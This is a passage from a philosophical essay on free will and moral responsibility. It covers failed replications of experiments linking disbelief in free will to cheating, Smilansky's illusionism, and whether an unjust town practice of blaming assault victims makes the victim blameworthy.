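Surveys of what people say about determinism do not show how they would behave if they came to believe in it, but two experiments reported in *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008) seemed to. In the first, some participants read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing that free will is an illusion, and others read a neutral passage from the same book. They then did arithmetic problems on a computer with a supposed fault that would show the answers unless they stopped it. Those who had read the argument against free will let the answers appear more often. In the second, participants read a series of statements and later paid themselves according to their score on a test. Those whose statements favoured determinism overpaid themselves.

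Other researchers soon reported that similar texts made people more aggressive, less helpful and less keen on retribution. Some concluded that scientists should be careful about telling the public that free will is an illusion.

A large project that repeated published psychology experiments later failed to reproduce the effect on cheating, according to *Communicating the Neuroscience of Psychopathy and Its Influence on Moral Behavior*. In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020), Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues reported five more attempts, with between 162 and 982 participants each. They had trouble even changing people's beliefs reliably, and found little support for a link between those beliefs and cheating.

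Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Schooler, who had helped to start this line of research, was a co-author. Texts and videos arguing against free will weakened belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations on average. This is a small change, which left the average person who saw them with a weaker belief than about 61 per cent of those who didn't.

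The effects on behaviour were less certain. The table gives them in standard deviations, and a positive number means that people exposed to the arguments against free will showed more of the behaviour.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect | 95% interval | Published only | Unpublished only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
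| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | −0.23 | −0.10 |

Only the effect on antisocial behaviour was statistically significant, and for all four outcomes the large effects came mostly from small experiments, which usually happens when small studies are published only if they find an effect. When Genschow and colleagues corrected for this bias, every effect fell to zero. In the cheating experiments with evidence that participants' beliefs had changed, the effect was 0.94, but three of the four results came from Vohs and Schooler's own paper. The introduction to *Free to be Healthy?*, a newer study of health behaviour, still lists more cheating among the effects of weakening belief in free will.

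These results fit the prediction that the practice doesn't depend on the belief, but they are a weak test of it. Other research suggests that when an experiment changes people's intentions, their behaviour changes only about half as much. If the same holds here, the effect on behaviour would be about 0.145 standard deviations, and an experiment would need roughly 750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The average experiment had fewer than 100. A modest real effect could therefore have gone unnoticed in most of them.

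It is also unclear which belief the texts changed. They weakened belief in dualism, the idea that the mind is separate from the body, about as much as belief in free will, and they made people more fatalistic, or more inclined to think that effort makes no difference. *‘Irresponsible and a Disservice’*, a critique of the early experiments, argues that those experiments had taught participants fatalism. Someone who thinks effort is pointless may well cheat, but a sceptic like Pereboom doesn't think effort is pointless. The questionnaires also don't isolate belief in ultimate responsibility, because they mostly ask whether people can choose and control what they do, and a compatibilist who rejects ultimate responsibility would say yes.

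Several studies have found that people who believe more strongly in free will tend to favour retributive punishment. The belief may not cause the harshness, since these people are also more likely to be conservative and to think the world is just. In an experiment with professional judges, reading arguments against free will changed their beliefs but not their judgements.

### Smilansky's illusion

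The Israeli philosopher Saul Smilansky warned of the dangers of disbelief in free will before any of these experiments. He holds that nobody has libertarian free will, but that most people believe they have it and are better off for believing it. He calls this position illusionism. In *Free Will and Illusion* (2000), he argues that it would be dangerous to take the belief away. He does not propose teaching people something false, because he thinks they already believe it.

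Illusionism is only part of Smilansky's view. In *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism*, Smilansky (2025) argues that compatibilists and sceptics are both partly right, and complains that many readers take him for a sceptic who recommends ordinary blame only because it is useful. He thinks it would be monstrous to punish a one-year-old for waking his parents to ask for milk, but fine to tell off a seventeen-year-old who did the same. The two differ in how much control they have, and he thinks this would matter even if determinism were true, because treating people according to what they controlled is part of respecting them. But he also agrees with the sceptic that there is something unfair about suffering for a character one did not ultimately create.

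The illusion keeps people from dwelling on that unfairness. Smilansky worries that they would otherwise think the guilty are ultimately no more to blame than the innocent, and would be less horrified by punishing the innocent. People tempted to do wrong could also expect to excuse themselves later by saying that nobody is ultimately responsible, and remorse and pride in achievement would both make less sense.

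The failed replications remove what looked like the best evidence for these fears, but they don't refute the fears. Reading one essay in a laboratory is very different from growing up in a society where teachers, judges and parents all deny free will. Genschow and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure might have effects that a single text does not. Smilansky's fear about the innocent also concerns what people would find unthinkable, which is hard to measure by testing whether students cheat at arithmetic.

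His argument is weaker where it assumes that blame and respect for the innocent need a false belief to support them. The twenty-country survey suggests that people readily blame a perpetrator who was not the ultimate source of the act. If Madigan is right that belief in basic desert is less widespread than sceptics suppose, there may also be less of an illusion to protect. Someone who gives up the illusion need not become a sceptic. Ruth could come to think that Daniel's desert depends on a practice worth keeping, and go on excusing accidents and sparing the innocent for the reasons the practice provides. The old worry about seeing through the rules is that her anger might then fade. None of these experiments tested this, because none offered participants a practice-based account in place of the belief they had weakened.

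One vignette experiment suggests that people can also become less punitive while still believing in free will and moral responsibility. In it, 180 members of Facebook groups linked to Brazilian universities recommended a sentence for a fictitious criminal after considering alternatives to ordinary punishment, some of which prevented reoffending better than others. The sentences had no real consequences, and members of university groups may be more open to alternatives than most voters. Still, reformers who want milder punishment may get further by showing that alternatives work than by persuading the public that criminals have no free will. Smilansky would have no reason to object to this approach, since it leaves belief in free will intact.

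## Unjust and mistaken practices of blame

Suppose that people in Clara's town have always blamed a woman when a man assaults her, saying that she has disgraced herself and her family. A man attacks Clara as she walks home. Her neighbours stop greeting her and her brother moves out, while the man goes back to work as usual. Everyone in the town knows the rule, nearly everyone accepts it, and nobody is mistaken about what happened. If people deserve blame whenever the rules of an existing practice assign it to them, Clara seems to deserve it.

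A defender of the practice-based view can start by checking whether the town is following its own rules. The townspeople may blame Clara for consenting because they falsely believe that no man can force a woman who really resists. By their own standards, they are then as wrong about her as Ruth would be about Daniel if somebody else had leaked her news. They may also accept a general principle that conflicts with the rule, such as that nobody should suffer for another person's crime. Many cruel customs are probably open to this kind of criticism. But a town could have the same rule without the false belief or the principle, and a defender of the view still has to address Clara's case there.

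### Is Clara blameworthy?

A relativist would say that Clara is blameworthy in her town but would not be in Ruth's, and that there is nothing more to ask. This has some appeal because societies do differ in what they excuse, but it implies that Clara is wrong when she says she did nothing to deserve this. Anyone who agreed with her would be wrong too, until enough people agreed to change the rule. The relativist also has to explain what happens if Clara moves to Ruth's city. If the rules of the place where the assault happened still apply, Ruth is mistaken in thinking her new neighbour innocent. If each person's own rules apply, Ruth and Clara's brother don't disagree about Clara, though they seem to.

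A more moderate answer is that Clara is blameworthy by the town's rules, but the town should change them. Quigley's comparison with a joke that shouldn't be funny and case for the least punitive practice that works both suggest this answer. The weakness of the answer is that "blameworthy by the town's rules" can mean two things. It may only describe how the rules classify Clara, as a historian might remark that something was treason under Tudor law. Nobody needs to dispute that description, but it gives the neighbours no reason to shun her. Or it may mean that Clara does deserve their coldness until the rules change. A reformer would then have to tell her both that her neighbours are treating her as she deserves and that she should help to stop them.

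Others may reply that the town's rule cannot belong to a responsibility practice, because holding people responsible means making demands on them, and a demand has to concern something they can do or refrain from doing. Clara did not do the thing for which the town blames her. This seems right, but the town can easily repair its rule by forbidding women to walk alone after dark. Clara knew that rule, could have followed it by giving up her job, and broke it. Vargas could object that the new rule makes people less sensitive to moral considerations, since it draws their attention to her walk and away from the attack. That is a good reason to call the rule bad, but it doesn't show that the rule is not part of the town's practice, because a practice that generally improves people can contain some rules that make them worse.

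### Authority over people who did not choose

Argetsinger and Vargas (2022) argue in *What's the Relationship Between the Theory and Practice of Moral Responsibility?* that an accurate description of a practice does not explain why it has authority over anyone. Nobody asked Clara, Ruth or Daniel whether they accepted the rules they lived under.

Perhaps people owe something for the benefits they receive. Rawls held that someone who willingly accepts the benefits of a just institution must do their part in it. Monti (2023), in *Are There Any Conventional Obligations?*, doubts that this is enough. He imagines an artist who uses the local park every day but plays football on the mornings when the neighbours clean it. The artist repays them with public art that they value far more than his help with the cleaning. The neighbours may still be entitled to blame him for not cleaning, and a duty to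 repay benefits can't explain why. Rawls's principle also doesn't help decide whether Clara's town is just, since it applies only to just institutions.

Lenman bases authority on what people could reasonably accept. He describes an imaginary country, Freedonia, where determinism is true and everybody knows it. On reaching adulthood, each Freedonian may accept responsibility, in a public ceremony, for everything they do from then on. Those who accept gain the respect and trust due to a citizen and become open to resentment and punishment, while those who decline keep something like the status of a child.

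Accepting is a gamble, because nobody can be certain how they will behave in twenty years. But most Freedonians know roughly what they are like, are fairly happy with their values, and trust themselves to act on them. From their position on that day, staying out of trouble is largely up to them. Excuses keep the gamble reasonable by ruling out most of the cases where getting into trouble would be sheer bad luck.

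Real societies do not offer this choice, and Lenman doesn't recommend it, partly because those who declined might become something like a class of natural slaves. He suggests instead that holding people responsible is fair if the terms are a gamble a reasonable person could accept. The town's original rule fails this test, because no young woman could think it was up to her whether a man would attack her. The rule against walking alone is harder to exclude, since obeying it is up to her. Lenman excludes it by stipulating that people in Freedonia incur resentment only for acts that are "wrong by our lights". That gives the right result, but the standard of wrongness comes from outside Freedonia. He could perhaps avoid the stipulation by arguing that no reasonable woman would accept a rule that confines women because of what men do.

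The gamble is less attractive to some people than to others. Suppose adult status is worth 10 more to someone than a child's status, and punishment for a serious crime would take away 40. Accepting is worthwhile if the chance of committing such a crime is below one in four. Most people can readily accept, but a young man who knows his own temper and puts the chance at one in three would do better to decline. He can do so in Freedonia, but elsewhere he has no choice, and he is one of the people the practice is most likely to punish. Lenman thinks a rational person would not opt out, because he would see the course of his life as under his control, but this young man has some reason to doubt that his is.

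### Recognising a demand

Van Schoelandt holds that resentment is fitting only if it rests on a mutually recognised demand. The neighbours' resentment of Clara meets this condition, since she has known her town's rule all her life. But *Moral Accountability and Social Norms* also requires the demand to be justified, and this one isn't, so their resentment is unfitting no matter how many of them feel it.

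This is a better answer than the relativist's, but the account has trouble with the man who attacked Clara. If nobody in the town has ever demanded that men leave women alone at night, he may not recognise any such demand, and then her resentment of him would be unfitting too. Van Schoelandt considers a similar objection about murderers. He replies that people who find it fitting to resent a murderer assume that the murderer knows the demand or should know it. Someone who did not know it would probably be severely mentally ill or intensely indoctrinated, and these conditions make resentment less fitting. But growing up in Clara's town might count as intense indoctrination, and it is hard to believe that her resentment is less fitting because the town has taught men so thoroughly to disregard her. The defender's best reply is that the man could hardly have failed to notice that she was objecting.

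In *Rank Offence*, Reis-Dennis avoids the problem by denying that resentment is mainly a demand for recognition. He thinks it responds to an unacceptable imbalance in social strength, created when someone violates another person's legitimate expectations, and involves a wish to restore the balance. Such resentment can make sense even if the offender is not a fully developed moral agent. Clara's resentment would then be fitting whatever the man understood. But her town does not regard her expectation of safety as legitimate, so Reis-Dennis, too, needs a standard that the town's rules do not supply.

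### Accountability by holding others accountable

Monti tries to explain how a convention can create an obligation that did not exist before. The rule about driving on the left doesn't quite do this, since drivers already had an obligation not to endanger people. His own example is a block of flats where nobody may hold a party after eight in the evening, and where the residents become accountable to one another by holding one another accountable. If a resident tells his neighbour Ann to stop a party that is keeping him awake, he can't object when she later holds him to the same rule, because people have equal standing, and he may not make a demand of her while denying her the right to make it of him.

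Monti adds that a convention binds people only if there is some value in their being accountable for what it requires. Otherwise a society of slave-owners could bind its members to return runaway slaves simply by reproaching those who didn't. A convention also doesn't bind people if it makes demands on them without letting them demand anything of others.

Suppose that Clara shunned another woman last year for the same reason that her neighbours now shun her. She can't complain that they are treating her worse than she treated someone else. But on Monti's account, her past conduct doesn't give them a right to blame her. Since the rule has no value, she and her neighbours should withdraw the demand. This seems right about people who have enforced a bad rule and then fall victim to it.

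The account has an odd result for sceptics. Monti says that people have conventional obligations only if they hold others accountable or engage with them in some similar way, such as by showing that they are ready to hold them accountable. A consistent sceptic who never blamed anyone might therefore be free to hold parties at midnight, even if the building's rules forbid them. Monti could reply that the sceptic still makes requests and complaints that rely on those rules, as most sceptics surely do.

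His account also allows for reform. When people first demand something new, nobody is yet accountable for meeting the demand, but Monti thinks they can still be justified in making it because they are inviting others to build a valuable practice. Van Schoelandt offers a useful caution about new norms. He describes an academic who wrote in support of transgender people but mentioned a public figure's former name, when the norm against doing so was so new that a well-meaning person might not have known what it required. Inviting people to follow a norm is easier to defend than resenting them for not knowing it.

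### Does the wrong depend on the practice?

Daniel can promise Ruth to keep a secret only because people have a practice of promising. If he breaks his promise, the person he wrongs is Ruth. On the view that he wrongs her by damaging the practice, or by taking advantage of those who keep it going, his victims would be everyone who benefits from promising, including himself. Nieswandt (2018), in *What Is Conventionalism about Moral Rights and Duties?*, traces this objection to T. M. Scanlon and notes that Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace accept it. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, contrasts theories that appeal to a duty to follow the rules of the practice with theories on which breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints.

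Kolodny and Wallace nevertheless think that promises need a practice. In *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003), they point out that saying "I promise" creates expectations only because people generally keep their promises. Suppose there were no such practice, and Daniel's only reason to keep quiet was that it would be wrong to disappoint Ruth. She would have no reason to rely on him unless he already had a reason to keep his word, and he would have no reason to keep it unless she relied on him. The practice breaks this circle by giving her a reason to expect that he will keep his word. Encarnacion's *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising* (2024) defends Scanlon's theory against the charge of circularity, but argues that it wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises.

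Nieswandt thinks a practice-based theory can identify the right victim if it keeps to Rawls's distinction between questions within a practice and questions about it. If you promise to transfer $100 to a friend, you owe her the money because you promised it to her. The dollar and a banking system have to exist, and the practice of promising has to be justified, but these are background conditions, not your reasons for paying.

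This works well for promises and secrets, but assault is different, because people can be injured whether or not a practice exists. The man would have wronged Clara even if her town had no rules about assault. Nieswandt allows that some moral duties may not belong to practices, and Monti thinks that at least some obligations are natural. The practice-based view of blame is probably more believable if it also accepts that some duties don't depend on practices. Conventions could then settle how people hold one another to account and fill gaps in shared principles, as Ferreira suggests, but they could not make Clara the wrongdoer. The constitutive claim would cover less than its boldest defenders want, and a believer in basic desert will ask why blameworthiness should depend on a practice if the wrong does not. The defender can answer that a small child may wrong someone without being accountable,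 so accountability involves something more than the wrong.

### The fairness objection

Clara's town blames her for something she could not control. Sceptics think the same is true of Daniel, since he could not have avoided being the sort of person he was when he sat down to lunch. They ask how it can be fair to sanction him.

Lenman replies that Freedonians didn't choose their characters either. On the day of the ceremony they accept their values, and if they dislike some of their desires, it is because of values they do accept. He can't see why the accidental origin of these values would make it unjust to hold people to a status they agreed to. He adds that nobody would escape this sort of luck even if determinism were false. This seems a good answer for people who actually agreed. But Daniel never agreed. Lenman only hopes that he would have, and hypothetical consent is a weaker reason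 for hurting someone.

*Compatibilism and Moral Claimancy* concedes more to the sceptic. In its example, neuroscientists press an "Ego Button" to make a politician selfish. This is much like Professor Plum's first case, and the paper accepts that such cases count against basic desert if determinism is true. It argues that blame can still be fair without basic desert, even when it expresses resentment.

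Someone may ask others to stop blaming him on the ground that he does not basically deserve it. They can sometimes reject this request because of the attitude it reveals. Suppose Daniel gives away Ruth's secret and tells her that the past and the laws of nature made him do it. He has never cared about determinism, and he was furious when she gave away a secret of his. He is using the argument cynically, to escape a standard that he expects her to meet, and she seems entitled to ignore him.

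This explains why such excuses are irritating, and it resembles Monti's point that people who make a demand can't refuse it when others make it. But the argument works only against cynics. If Daniel is a sincere sceptic who forgave Ruth last year for the same reason, his request reveals no bad attitude. Even a cynic's complaint may be correct, just as a thief may be right that someone stole his wallet. So although the argument can show that Daniel is in no position to complain, Ruth may still wonder whether his complaint is correct.

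### Power

The American philosopher Michelle Ciurria thinks that ordinary blame in real societies works much as it does in Clara's imaginary town. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* and the exchanges that follow it discuss her book *An Intersectional Feminist Theory of Moral Responsibility*. In her reply to the philosopher John Doris, she argues that P. F. Strawson wrongly treated the reactive attitudes as natural and private, and that they help to keep some groups below others. Men call women loose or frigid, so women are blamed whatever they do. Colleges treat disabled students as unreasonable when they ask for equal access without a medical diagnosis. Privileged people, meanwhile, receive generous excuses, often for ignorance that Ciurria thinks they have an interest in preserving.

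Doris had assumed that anger is often a reliable guide, and he tests this on a seemingly easy case, in which you see a parent hit a small child in a supermarket and feel a flash of rage. The evidence suggests that hitting children harms them, so the anger looks justified. But by one estimate 85 per cent of American children have received corporal punishment by middle school, so most parents are in a poor position to be indignant. Approval of the punishment also varies with region, religion and education. Doris concludes that even here, anyone who endorses their own anger is claiming an authority that other people may dispute.

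Ciurria wants people to use blame against oppression. On her account, people deserve blame for the part their actions play in oppressive systems, even if those actions don't reflect their agency. She would therefore blame Clara's neighbours and not Clara, and she would not excuse them for never having known any other rule.

Her diagnosis seems stronger than her remedy. She sometimes defends blaming people who could not have known better, arguing that blame can be a way to protest, bear witness or show solidarity. Suppose Clara's elderly mother, who grew up with the rule and has never left the town, cannot bring herself to speak to her daughter. Blaming the mother harshly might well help discredit the rule. But Clara's neighbours could also say that blaming Clara serves a purpose that matters to them, as could a scapegoat's accusers. The requirement that people be blamed only for what they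 could have avoided protects Clara, and a theory that drops it for her mother offers a weaker reply to the neighbours.

Sofia Jeppsson, another contributor, draws the opposite lesson about excuses. She recalls driving friends away while she was slipping in and out of psychosis. She does not want to be treated as having had no agency at all, because she thinks this isolates a person, but she would like the allowances that privileged people already get when they are tired or stressed. Extending good excuses to people who now go without them seems a better reform than abolishing excuses. Other critics question whether Ciurria's theory is still about responsibility. Vargas suggests Ciurria may be putting blame to a new use, and Bruce Waller thinks the whole system is beyond repair.

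### Bias

People also blame unfairly when the rules are good. Argetsinger and Vargas review research in which people form quick impressions of how warm and competent others are, and seldom revise them much. Liking, mood, social role and the severity of the outcome all affect how much control people think someone had. Because Ruth lost a project, she may believe that Daniel could have foreseen more, though he would have known just as much if her manager had let her keep it. The way a story presents the facts also affects people's judgments.

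In one of Argetsinger and Vargas's examples, Tara glances at a headline about a repeat offender charged with shooting a shop assistant, and hopes the authorities lock him up for good. In another version, she reads on, learns that a notoriously racist district attorney brought the earlier case against him, and begins to have doubts. Neither reaction depends on whether the man could recognise moral reasons or control what he did, which is what theories of responsibility say matters. Argetsinger and Vargas say that nobody has measured how common such cases are and that the figure could be 15 or 85 per cent, though they suspect it is high.

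Suppose people regularly blame those they dislike. If responsibility is whatever the practice makes it, then disliking someone looks like one of the practice's standards for blame, and a theorist who calls it a mistake needs a basis outside the practice for saying so. A defender can reply that a practice includes the rules people accept as well as what they do. Argetsinger and Vargas imagine asking someone whether he is blaming a man for the colour of his skin, and he answers, "Of course not!" The denial may be false, but it suggests that he accepts a rule against blaming people for their skin colour, and others can hold him to it. This defence is less useful for influences that people would not reject, such as the severity of the harm, which many think should affect blame.

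Tara ends by asking her wife what she thinks. This is a sensible check if her wife has read a different report or doesn't share her fear of crime. It is less useful if they read the same newspaper and share the same prejudices, and in Clara's town almost anyone Tara asked would tell her that Clara was to blame.
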